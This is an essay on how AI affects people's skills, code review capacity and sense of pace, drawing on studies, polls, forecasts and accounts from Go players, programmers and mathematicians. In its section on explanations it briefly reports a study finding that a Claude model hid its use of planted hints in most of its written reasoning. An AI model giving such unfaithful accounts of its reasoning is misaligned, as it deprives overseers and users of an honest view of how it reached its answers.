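Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested whether practising with AI improved pupils' own ability in maths, in a study of nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. After the same lessons, one group practised with only their books and notes, a second could also use a chatbot based on GPT-4, and a third used a version that gave hints written by teachers instead of answers. During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised scores by 48 percent and the hint version by 127 percent. All the pupils then took an exam without AI. Those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent worse than those who had used only books and notes, while the hint group scored about the same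 as the books-only group.

The pupils in the ordinary-chatbot group didn't think they had learned less. So a person could believe her ability was rising with the technology while it was falling, and she would find out only when she had to work without help.

Experienced professionals may lose skills too. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. They looked only at examinations done without AI. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of these examinations. The rate fell to 22.4 percent in the three months after.

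The study didn't assign patients at random, and its figures suggest another explanation. Once the centres had AI, doctors using it found adenomas in only about 25 percent of examinations, which was also below the rate before AI was introduced. Either the AI didn't help or something else had changed, such as the mix of patients. Doctors may plausibly have lost some skill, but three months is a short time for that to explain the whole fall.

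Some evidence from 2026 supports the school results. Hannon mentions a recent study of 26,811 pupils in central China, in which using AI raised homework marks but closed-book exam results later fell sharply. In PISA, 46 percent of pupils in OECD countries said they used chatbots for learning at least once a week. According to The Indian Express' *Math and reading scores fall to record lows*, pupils who used AI to learn and had been taught to judge its answers tended to do better than frequent users who hadn't been taught this. Better schools may be more likely to teach it, so it isn't clear how much the teaching itself helped. But the hint version in Turkey also suggests that the harm depends on how people use the tool.

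### Twice the code, about the same amount of careful reading

A tool can also raise what people produce without raising what they understand. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told them to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for others to check before it becomes part of the product.

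Developers went from submitting 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers' main estimate is that AI raised each developer's output by about 46 percent, which explains only part of the increase. The changes also became larger, so developers weren't simply splitting the same work into more pieces.

Human review did not keep up with the number of changes. Some developers had joined or become more active, so the total number of changes rose 3.1-fold, while the number of human reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share that received at least one review comment written by a person fell from about 39 to 21 percent.

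The table combines these shares with the growth in volume. It is a rough calculation from the researchers' rounded figures.

| For every 100 changes in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total changes | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | about 145 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | about 100 |

People commented on about two thirds more changes than before, but the number that no person had reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while approving about twice as many without comment. Comments are an imperfect measure of understanding, since someone can read code carefully without leaving any, but the amount of careful reading per person seems to have hardly changed.

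The company saw no sudden drop in quality and didn't have to undo a larger share of changes. In the two weeks after a change labelled as AI-written went into the product, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature to the same collection of code. Users might therefore never notice that fewer people understood the software. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss outages and code that becomes harder to maintain over several years.

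Other evidence points the same way, though less clearly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 percent of changes that showed no sign of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes that did. The gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell below 30 percent. Their rate was already only about 50 percent in early 2024, before such tools were in use, so AI explains at most part of the difference.

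Developers at the company also took months to adapt to AI. Their output rose by only about 12 percent when they started using it, and took roughly nine months to double. Over nine months, a capability that doubles every seven months grows about 2.4-fold, and one that doubles every four months grows almost fivefold. The developers' output kept rising even though Anthropic released three new models while they were learning. This suggests that new models didn't make their practice worthless, although the researchers couldn't separate the effect of practice from that of better models.

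### What brain implants can do so far

Augmentation would change people themselves. In 1993 Vinge used the term "intelligence amplification" for any improvement in people's ability to get information and share it. He thought it was probably an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than building an AI from scratch, because the hardest problems were already solved in the human brain. Amplification was already under way by this definition. He thought someone with a doctorate and a good computer workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test.

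He also discussed direct links to the brain. He thought a link of 100 bits per second would be very useful to stroke patients who could otherwise only choose items from a menu. A connection through the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second.

Current implants are below the lower figure. In 2024 Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, moved a computer cursor at about 8 bits per second. Later users have reached about 10, roughly the speed of an able-bodied person with a mouse. Implants that decode speech are somewhat faster. Francis Willett and colleagues (2023) enabled a woman with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body, to communicate at 62 words a minute. Ordinary speech carries about 39 bits per second at around 160 words a minute, so her rate was roughly 15 bits per second before allowing for errors.

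Few people have such implants. Michelle Patrick-Krueger and colleagues (2024) counted 67 participants in trials of implanted interfaces over about 25 years. Neuralink said in January 2026 that it had enrolled 21 people. Nearly all users have paralysis from a spinal injury, ALS or a stroke. The implants restore some of the abilities they have lost, which can transform their lives, but no implant has made a healthy person think better.

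A rate of 10 bits per second is a hundred-thousandth of Vinge's million. Most implants also send signals out of the brain, while amplification would require sending signals in. Even that might not help much, because the eyes already send the brain about ten million bits per second, and Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister (2025) estimate that people think and act at only about 10. Other researchers dispute how they count, since much of what the brain does never appears in behaviour. But if the estimate is even roughly right, the limit is how fast people think, and a faster connection would only bring the nurse more information than she could use.

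Vinge foresaw part of this problem. He wrote that putting a grid of fast receivers into an adult brain "certainly won't do it", and suggested that the grid might have to be present while the brain developed in the embryo. He proposed trying this in animals first. If he was right, the first people with high-capacity links would have to be born with them. Even if doctors could do this in 2030, the children would be no older than ten in 2040.

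Choosing among embryos would be just as slow and would achieve less. Ehud Karavani and colleagues (2019) estimated that parents who picked the embryo with the best genetic score from about ten could expect a gain of about 2.5 IQ points, roughly what the Flynn effect used to produce in a decade.

Speeding up an existing mind might not be enough either. Vinge called a human-like mind that only runs faster "weak superhumanity", and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. The earlier calculation about a person who speeds up along with the technology was based on the assumption that extra time is all she needs. With that time she might read every manual and still be unable to grasp an idea that is beyond a human mind at any speed.

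### What an explanation can restore

Of the three routes, only tools could help many adults within ten years. They might help most with understanding, because the nurse could ask an AI what another system was doing and keep asking until she understood. Software developers already use AI this way. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 percent of respondents used AI to understand code changes or guide their review, and 89 percent checked whether AI-written comments were valid.

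Developers can check such comments because they could have worked out most of the answers themselves. The nurse would be less able to check an explanation from a superhuman system. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether or not it was right. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic slipped hints into questions and found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to reach its answer, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better, but a plausible account of how a system reached a decision can be wrong.

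She would then be like Eddie in Brisbane, who was satisfied with a mistaken explanation of the bridge. She could test her explanation by using it to predict what the system would do with the next ten patients. If her predictions didn't improve, the explanation gave her no understanding she could use. Otherwise, AI would have restored some of her understanding without making her any cleverer.

This would help much less with predicting the future. Even with a correct explanation of the current system, the nurse wouldn't know what next year's will be able to do. She could ask an AI for a forecast, and it might well be better than her own. But the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict today what people will discover only tomorrow, and her prospects may depend on such discoveries. Other people would also act on their own AI's forecasts, for example by all training for the same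 safe job.

Whether greater ability reduces overload depends largely on who sets the amount of work. In the software company, AI sped up coding, but management had doubled the target, so each reviewer got twice as many changes to check. An employer could instead use the time saved to give people shorter days or more time for checking. Greater ability might not affect the sense of rupture at all, since someone can adapt well to a new life and still remember exactly when the old one ended.

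Some people would not have these aids, and not only for lack of money. The software company set no limit on AI use, yet 113 of the 564 developers in the main analysis never adopted the two tools it tracked. The heaviest users also pulled well ahead of the rest, though they may have been more productive to begin with. Vinge feared that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", because people evolved to treat competition as deadly.

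People who depend on an aid and then lose it could be worse off than those who never had one. The Turkish pupils lost theirs for an exam, where the only consequence was a lower mark. If the nurse's hospital had relied on AI for ten years and the system failed one night, she would have to decide which patients to admit with skills she might not have used since she was a student.

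## What surveys and forecasts show about the pace people feel and foresee

People can say whether life feels rushed or AI seems to be moving too fast, even if they can't tell whether their own skills have faded. For sixty years sociologists have asked people whether they feel rushed, and in 2026 pollsters have repeatedly asked whether AI is moving too fast. The answers are mainly evidence about overload and the sense of rupture. Forecasts test foresight more strictly, because forecasters give dates and scores before anyone knows the outcome.

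### Whether life has sped up

In *Social Acceleration*, the German sociologist Hartmut Rosa (2013) argues that modern societies have accelerated in three ways. Technology moves people, messages and goods faster. Social change makes knowledge, institutions and relationships go out of date sooner, so experience can guide expectation, in Koselleck's terms, for a shorter time. The pace of life also rises, meaning that people do more in the same day. Rosa's *What is Social Acceleration* mentions fast food, speed dating, power naps and multitasking as reactions to a shortage of time. Zantvoort notes in a blog post on the theory that most discussion of acceleration has focused on technology alone.

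Time becomes scarcer whenever the number of tasks grows faster than the speed of doing them. This can explain the third part, which is otherwise puzzling because faster machines should leave people with more free time. Suppose a clerk spends two hours a day writing ten letters, at twelve minutes each. If email halves the time per message, she saves an hour, but if she then has forty messages to answer, she needs four hours. The software reviewers whose colleagues doubled their output also had less time because their tasks multiplied.

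Time-use diaries, in which people record what they did during a day, can test this third claim without relying on a general impression of being busy. If Rosa is right, later diaries should show more activities packed into each hour. In *Busyness as the badge of honour for the new superordinate working class*, the sociologist Jonathan Gershuny found no substantial evidence that leisure in Britain had become denser between 1961 and 2001. However, high status, which used to go with more leisure, had come to go with less. He tentatively suggested that saying "I'm busy" had become a way of claiming to be important.

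Gershuny and his colleague Oriel Sullivan later extended the British record to 2015. Sexton reports in *The idea that people are busier than ever is surprisingly untrue* that they found people were sleeping more, about eight and a half hours a night. They concluded that the speeding-up of life might be more of a "folk narrative" than an everyday experience.

But people do say they feel hurried. Wajcman's *Pressed for Time* treats the pace of life as partly subjective and notes that a growing share of people report being short of time. She draws partly on the American researcher John Robinson, who had been asking adults since 1965 whether they always feel rushed. In a 2013 article, "Americans Less Rushed But No Happier", however, Robinson reported that the trend had reversed. Smartphones were spreading by then, so a simple link between new devices and hurry looks doubtful. Mullan and Wajcman's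 *Work extension and mobile devices* compared British diaries from 2000 and 2015 and found only a small increase in work extending beyond its usual bounds.

Diaries tend to miss brief interruptions, since someone who glances at her phone twenty times during dinner will probably just write "dinner". Even so, the third part of Rosa's theory has weak support as a claim about the average person, though the first two parts don't depend on it. Communication changed enormously between 1961 and 2015 without clearly making the day fuller, which is evidence against the idea that fast technology must produce overload, at least while people remain free to ignore much of it.

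### Whether the years go by faster

When researchers ask people whether time passes faster for them now than it used to, about 70 percent usually say yes. Most respondents were young adults, so ageing can't be the whole explanation. Marc Wittmann and Sandra Lehnhoff gave questionnaires to 499 people aged 14 to 94 for *Age effects in perception of time* (2005). Age affected their answers, but accounted for at most 10 percent of the variation.

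William Friedman and Steve Janssen asked 1,865 adults in two countries similar questions for *Aging and the speed of time* (2010). People of all ages said that time passed quickly, and their answers differed very little by age except when they were asked about the last ten years. Even then the effect was small, as Jarrett notes in *Doubt cast on the maxim that time goes faster* (2010). According to The Dish's *Time Flies?* (2010), age accounted for 4 percent of the variation in answers about the last decade, while feeling busy and rushed accounted for 10 percent of the variation in how fast time seemed to pass.

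Neither study can show whether technology makes the years seem to pass faster, because each compared people of different ages at about the same time. It would be more useful to compare thirty-year-olds in 1996 with thirty-year-olds in 2026. The studies do provide a baseline, though. People of every age already felt that time was passing quickly in 2010, years before chatbots, so it would be ordinary for the nurse to say in 2035 that the last few years have flown by.

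### Is AI moving too fast?

At least four American polls in 2026 asked about the pace of AI. Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) asked registered voters about the use of AI in the country. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) and YouGov (2026) asked whether AI was advancing too quickly. A poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked about how fast the technology was developing. Labow (2026) summarises that poll in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) gives further results.

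| Poll, 2026 | Who answered | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | about 60% | about 30% | 6% |
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February | 5,119 adults | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | US adults | 65% | 22% | 1% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | 64% | 27% | 8% |

The polls in the table found similar majorities saying "too fast", but the figures can't be read as a trend because the questions differed and only some polls reported how many people weren't sure. A similar YouGov question three weeks before the one in the table got 71 percent, and the gap between those two YouGov results is bigger than the gap between any two figures in the "too fast" column. Results by age also differ. In the Fox poll, voters over 65 were more likely than those under 30 to say "too fast", while the Los Angeles Times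 reports more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60.

"Too fast" is also an ambiguous answer. A passenger who says a car is going too fast may be frightened, or may just have seen the speed limit. Two thirds of Americans could think AI is advancing faster than the law while feeling nothing unusual themselves. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports people's views about policy. In its mid-September poll of 2,051 adults, people wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it completely.

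Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came closer to measuring foresight by asking 1,397 adults in March whether AI was developing faster than they had expected. Fifty-one percent said faster, 38 percent about as fast and 8 percent not as fast. This is at least some evidence that people were surprised, mostly by how fast AI was developing. But they were recalling their expectations after the fact, and many had probably never formed any.

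### More worry, but no more felt change

Quinnipiac had asked Americans some of the same questions in April 2025, and Quinnipiac University (2026) lists both sets of answers. The share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44 to 55 percent, and the share who expected it to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 to 70 percent. But the share who said AI currently affected their day-to-day lives a lot was 21 percent in both years. The share who felt no effect at all went from 14 to 17 percent, a change within the margin of error.

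That year Americans became more worried about the changes AI would bring, but they did not report that more of those changes had arrived. In the Fox poll, 53 percent of voters said AI had not made much difference in their lives. These voters can hardly feel a rupture yet, though they may expect one.

People worry much less about their own jobs than about jobs in general. In the 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 30 percent of employed people were very or somewhat concerned that AI would make their job obsolete, up from 21 percent a year earlier. These views are compatible, because if AI removed a tenth of all jobs, the 70 percent who expected fewer jobs would be right, and so would most of the people who expected to keep theirs.

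The longest series with consistent wording comes from Pew Research Center (2026), which asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. Pew changed the wording after 2021, so the comparison starts in December 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38 percent then to 52 percent by the summer of 2023, and was still 52 percent in June 2026. If the length of tasks AI can do doubled every seven months, it would have grown about 32-fold since the summer of 2023.

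Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that answers changed a good deal within age groups even though the overall average stayed flat.

| More concerned than excited | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% | 38% |
| July–August 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% | 52% |
| June 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% | 52% |

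Concern rose by 13 points among the youngest adults after 2023 and fell by 12 among people aged 50 to 64. One possible reason is that younger people have most of their working lives ahead of them and are now choosing courses and careers, decisions that suffer most when the future becomes harder to predict. This is a guess, because the survey had no question about people's reasons.

Whether Americans say AI will harm or help them depends heavily on the answers a poll offers. In February, Pew asked about the next twenty years and found 31 percent expecting a negative effect on themselves and 23 percent a positive one, but it also offered "equally positive and negative", which 27 percent chose. YouGov's poll in May and June found 35 percent negative and 37 percent positive. Quinnipiac, which in effect asked people to pick a side, found 55 percent expecting harm.

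None of this measures overload. In an earlier YouGov (2026) survey, 1,099 adult citizens could choose several words for their feelings about advances in AI, and 54 percent chose "cautious", 47 percent "concerned" and 38 percent "skeptical". But a cautious person may be coping very well. To measure overload, pollsters would have to ask about symptoms, as Inkeles and Smith did with factory workers.

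A calm answer also doesn't show that the respondent understands AI. In YouGov's May–June poll, 43 percent thought AI reasoned worse than people do, 21 percent about the same and 17 percent better. These groups can't all be right, so many people's calm or worry rests on a mistaken view of how well AI reasons.

### Feeling and exposure

People may feel little change because they have had little contact with AI. In Pew's February poll, 49 percent of American adults used chatbots and 24 percent did so every day, so about half knew them mainly from the news or other people's use. OpenAI counted 400 million weekly users of ChatGPT in February 2025, 800 million that October and more than 900 million in February 2026. Firms have adopted AI more slowly. In answers to an unchanged Census Bureau question, the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to figures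 cited in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok.

People with more exposure to AI were less pessimistic about it in one survey but more concerned in another. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July 2026. Of those who had not used AI in the past month, 54 percent expected it to have a negative effect on the country over ten years, compared with 29 percent of heavy users. But in the Quinnipiac poll, half of those who felt they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31 percent of those who felt they knew hardly anything. People who dislike AI may avoid using it, and people who fear it may read more about it, so neither result shows how exposure affects people's views.

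In Annenberg's survey, 1,241 of the participants had answered the same questions in February or March. Their view of AI's effect on the country did not change significantly over those four months, even though the software kept advancing, but opposition to new data centres in their own area rose by about 12 points.

In surveys that Pew conducted in 2024 and published in April 2025, 47 percent of about a thousand American AI experts were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 11 percent of the public. The experts knew more about AI, and many also earned their living from it. Their excitement is little indication of how well they can predict its progress, and their forecasting record is poor.

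Differences between countries are at least as large. Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) found that products using AI made 62 percent of Britons nervous and 29 percent excited, compared with averages of 50 and 51 percent across 32 countries. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) reports that more than 80 percent of respondents in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. Low use can't easily explain the nervousness. In a survey for Google, Ipsos (2026) found that more than half of respondents in 20 of 21 countries had used an AI application in the past year. The same models are available in London and Kuala Lumpur, so how people feel about AI must depend a lot on local politics, wages and recent history.

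Even if most people expect AI to change their lives profoundly, there is no guarantee that most will later say it has. In an Ipsos survey published by the World Economic Forum (2022), 60 percent of adults in 28 countries expected AI to change their daily lives profoundly in the next three to five years. By 2026 most of that time had passed, and 35 percent of Britons said that such a change had happened to them. The comparison is loose, because Britons were never typical of the 28 countries.

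### Two milestones

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine that could pass for a person in conversation should count as thinking. He predicted that within about fifty years, an average questioner would have no more than a 70 percent chance of telling the two apart after five minutes. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the test in 2025, having each questioner chat with a person and a machine at once for five minutes and then say which was the person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular kind of character, questioners picked it as the human 73 percent of the time, well above the 50 percent expected by chance.

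For decades, people had expected the day a machine passed the Turing test to be historic. Pew's figures show no sign that it shook the American public. The share who were more concerned than excited about AI was 51 percent in August 2024, before the result came out, and 50 percent in June 2025, a few months after. Many people had been using chatbots for two years by then, which had presumably changed what seemed normal to them. There were also reasons not to be impressed. Without instructions to adopt a persona, GPT-4.5 passed as human in only 36 percent of its conversations, and ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, did so in 23 percent.

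The second milestone was artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In early September 2026, OpenAI began releasing its model GPT-6 Astra and announced that it had saturated ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, measured a score of 99.9 percent when Astra ran inside software with memory-management features that OpenAI had designed, and 62.7 percent when it ran with the foundation's standard software. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was general intelligence, and within days the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the field, disputed that it was.

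Vinge expected the arrival of superhuman minds to be very obvious. General intelligence is a lower standard, yet specialists who had seen the scores still disagreed about whether a machine had met it. Three weeks later, 64 percent of Americans polled by AP-NORC said AI was moving too fast, about the same share as in polls from earlier in the year. The polls asked different questions, so a small reaction could have gone undetected. A shared sense of rupture would probably have shown up somewhere, but no pollster seems to have asked about it directly.

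### Forecasts that were too slow and too fast

The Forecasting Research Institute asks specialists and "superforecasters", people who did unusually well in past forecasting contests, to predict the same events. In 2022 it asked when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. The typical specialist said 2030 and the typical superforecaster 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. In another of the institute's studies, early in 2025, most experts thought AI would not match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems until after 2030. Within months, testing suggested that a model already did. In 2026 the institute concluded from recent test results that the median expert on its current panel was still substantially underestimating progress.

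Other forecasts overestimated the pace. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, described month by month how AI might become superhuman by the end of 2027. Early in 2026, two of its authors found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65 percent of the predicted speed. The group had already moved its dates later, and in April 2026 it moved them earlier.

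On Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter a forecast, the predicted date of the first general AI system has also moved both ways. In 2020 it was about fifty years away. By the end of 2024 the forecast had moved to around 2031, but it slipped to about 2033 by early 2026 and was October 2032 in July 2026. The predicted date was therefore a little over six years away in both late 2024 and mid-2026. This looks like Lorrey's retreating horizon, although a year and a half is a short time and an earlier date could still prove right.

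A change in a forecast doesn't show that it was wrong, and nobody can score these dates until the event happens or fails to happen. But the disagreement between forecasts already makes it harder to choose a career. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median date of 2050, assuming that general intelligence arrives this century. Their definition was more demanding than the one on Metaculus, which explains some of the gap. A 25-year-old who takes both forecasts seriously has to plan for a working life that might change completely at 31 or at 49.

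It isn't clear whether forecasting errors are growing. The examples above come from different questions, and people remember the most embarrassing misses. A fair test would ask the same kind of question every year, always about the same distance ahead, and count how often the result fell inside the range that forecasters had called 80 percent likely. If that share dropped from 80 percent to 60 and then to 40, foresight would be getting worse. This test is difficult to run for AI because systems reach the top of a benchmark and forecasters then have to move to a new one.

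Forecast errors could also grow as progress speeds up, even if forecasters get no worse. Suppose a forecaster always overestimates the doubling time of AI capability by a fifth. If the true doubling time is seven months, after three years AI will be 1.8 times as capable as she predicted. If it is four months, AI will be 2.8 times as capable. So when progress is faster, the same relative mistake does more damage to anyone who relied on her forecast.

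These forecasts all concern machines rather than people's own plans. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York has better material for studying those plans than any AI forecasting site. Every month since 2013, it has asked a panel of American households how likely they think they are to lose their jobs within a year, and it interviews the same people repeatedly for up to twelve months. Researchers could compare those answers with what happened, separately for workers in jobs that AI can largely do and workers in jobs it can't. If the first group's forecasts became steadily less accurate while the second group's stayed as accurate as before, AI would be the most likely cause.

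## What people say whose own work AI has overtaken

Some people can already describe what it is like to be good at something and then see a machine do it better. A survey of households could not capture that experience, though it could show whether workers are getting worse at foreseeing the loss of their jobs. Go professionals have lived with superhuman programs for ten years. Programmers and mathematicians may be partway through the same change, and the staff of AI companies see it most closely. Outside their own work, most of life went on as before, so none of them has lived through a transition to superhuman intelligence in nearly every field.

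### Go after the match

In *8 years later*, a reflection on Google's website, Lee Se-dol admits that he took his 2016 match against AlphaGo for a casual experiment and expected an easy win. He lost four of the five games. According to Blue Roof Politics' *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI*, Lee wrote in his memoir that he had reviewed AlphaGo's games five months before the match and thought it no better than an amateur. Ten turns into the first game, he could tell that something had changed.

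Few people knew more about Go than Lee Sedol, but he failed to foresee how well the program would play five months later because he assumed it would stay roughly as good as it had been.

Lee also found the match strange. He told Google Korea that AlphaGo lacked the rhythm human players have. In The Asia Business Daily's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall*, he recalls being mentally exhausted after the third defeat and then feeling more at ease. He won the next game, so any overload lasted only a few days.

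His sense of rupture lasted much longer. When he retired in 2019, he said that even the best human player would still face "an entity that cannot be defeated" (ITPro, *Go champion quits because of "unbeatable" AI*). Five years later he told the *New York Times* that losing to AI had in a sense meant "my entire world was collapsing" (quoted in The Decoder, *Former Go champion Lee Sedol still seems to be struggling*). He had thought of Go as an art that expressed a player's character, and an efficient program had beaten him at it. But AI was probably not his only reason for retiring. He was 36, younger players were overtaking him, and he had been in a long dispute with the Korean players' association.

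By 2026 Lee Sedol sounded calmer. In March he asked an AI agent in ordinary language to build a Go program, which took it about 20 minutes, and he spoke of a new era of collaboration. He was appearing at an AI start-up's event, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go*, so he had reason to sound positive. In July he told business leaders that only humans have conviction, philosophy and narrative (Jo, 2026, *Lee Sedol Says AI Will Widen Social Gaps*).

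Other players reacted differently. Fan Hui, the European champion, lost all five of his official games to AlphaGo months before Lee played it, then helped DeepMind test it and said it had made him see the game in a new way. Most professionals kept playing and now train with programs every day. The top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, chooses the same move as the AI more than 37 percent of the time, according to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*. He plays a different move nearly two-thirds of the time, though many positions have several moves that are almost equally good.

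These players have lost some of their understanding of the game. Fanatical Futurist's *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike* (2026) describes them copying the AI's moves as closely as they can, even when they don't know what the moves are for. Lee compares learning from AI to looking at the answer sheet. In a discussion of *How Go players disempower themselves to AI*, someone who had been at a Go school complains that the engines are too strong to be good partners, and that reviewing a game with one felt hollow because it replaced a conversation with another person.

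Go professionals still have careers because tournaments are between humans, which is what audiences want to watch. The nurse doesn't have that protection, since no patient would choose a worse diagnosis just because a human had struggled to make it.

### Programmers: thrilled, and behind

Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its software in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. This is the company's own figure about its own product, and it measures the amount of code rather than its importance, but it is still a large change within fifteen months.

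In *Import AI 458* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes returning to work in late February after going on paternity leave in November 2025. While he was away, the company had released a new model, Opus 4.6. He had tried it at home and knew it was good, but he "hadn't intuited" how much it had changed the office. Some colleagues had stopped writing code altogether and spent their time giving the model tasks and checking the results. Clark noticed how much had changed because he had been away.

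In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. They said they used Claude for about 60 percent of their work, but most thought they could hand over no more than a fifth of their work completely. Six months later, some of their colleagues were handing over all their coding. Many interviewees enjoyed taking on work outside their specialty. Others feared losing the deep skills they needed to supervise the model, missed asking their colleagues for help, or suspected that their work would make them unnecessary.

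The same person can enjoy the change and feel left behind by it. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had since left, wrote in December 2025 that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. A month later he said that AI agents wrote most of his code and that programming had become more fun, but that he was slowly losing the ability to write code by hand. Nolan Lawson, a web developer, was sadder. In *We Mourn Our Craft* (2026), he accepted that the tools worked but wrote that programmers would miss shaping code themselves.

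Clark and Karpathy both place the change in the winter of 2025–26, though neither was asked for a date. We would expect such agreement if the rupture were real. But two prominent people in AI are a small sample, and the typical programmer may have noticed much less. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of some 49,000 developers, 64 percent did not see AI as a threat to their job, and more respondents distrusted its accuracy than trusted it. The survey was taken before that winter, so it can't show whether developers have since changed their minds.

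The best evidence of overload comes from Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, who studied an American technology company of about 200 people for eight months in 2025. The company didn't require anyone to use AI. Employees who used it worked faster, took on tasks that used to belong to others, and let work spread into lunch breaks and evenings. They took on the extra work themselves because so much suddenly seemed possible, whereas management had set it at the software company that doubled its output target.

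But exhilaration is a poor measure of what a tool achieves. In a 2025 experiment, METR asked 16 experienced developers to do 246 tasks on software they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The developers expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved 20 percent. In fact, they took 19 percent longer with it. Newer tools are much better, and when METR tried to repeat the experiment, many developers avoided submitting tasks they might have to do without AI. But if skilled people can misjudge whether a tool speeds them up or slows them down, their statements about how fast their world is changing need checking too.

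### Mathematicians and the date they did not foresee

Mathematics changed later and faster. Epoch AI tests models on FrontierMath, a set of research-level maths problems. The best score on its hardest tier rose from about 5 percent in July 2025 to 97.6 percent in September 2026, on a corrected version of the set. When FrontierMath launched in late 2024, the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Terence Tao thought AI would be unable to solve its hardest problems for at least several years.

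Forecasts over a few months also failed. In January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt, who follows AI closely, put current models at about the level of contest problems. Alberto (2026) notes in *The Month AI Conquered Math* that this was out of date by May. That month an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among a given number of points in a plane.

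Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, predicted in 2000 that computers would transform pure mathematics within a hundred years, after a golden age in which they did only the boring parts. His research group in Cambridge later tried to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) writes that language models have now removed one of the main reasons for that work. He had always known this might happen, but "the speed at which it happened has taken us by surprise".

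He correctly predicted what would happen but got the date wrong, and he needed the date to choose a research programme. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026) reports that on two occasions GPT-5.6 Pro solved a problem at the first attempt after he had spent considerable time on it. He found this strange and "not particularly pleasant".

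A reporter who talked to more than 20 mathematicians at their world congress in July found many of them optimistic. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* describes a graduate student who once had to read a 500-page textbook to find out whether it was useful, and could now use AI to go straight to the results he needed. Yu Deng, who had just won a Fields Medal, expected AI to fill in technical details while people came up with the theories. Jacob Tsimerman, another Fields medalist, thought AI would very soon be better than professional mathematicians at what they currently do, and announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team.

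On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid flow. Three days later, 25 Fields medallists, including Deng, issued a declaration, which *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) reproduces in full. Deng had been reassuring students seven weeks earlier, but he hadn't necessarily changed his mind, since the declaration accepts that AI could help mathematics and mostly objects to how companies use it.

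### Solved, checked, understood

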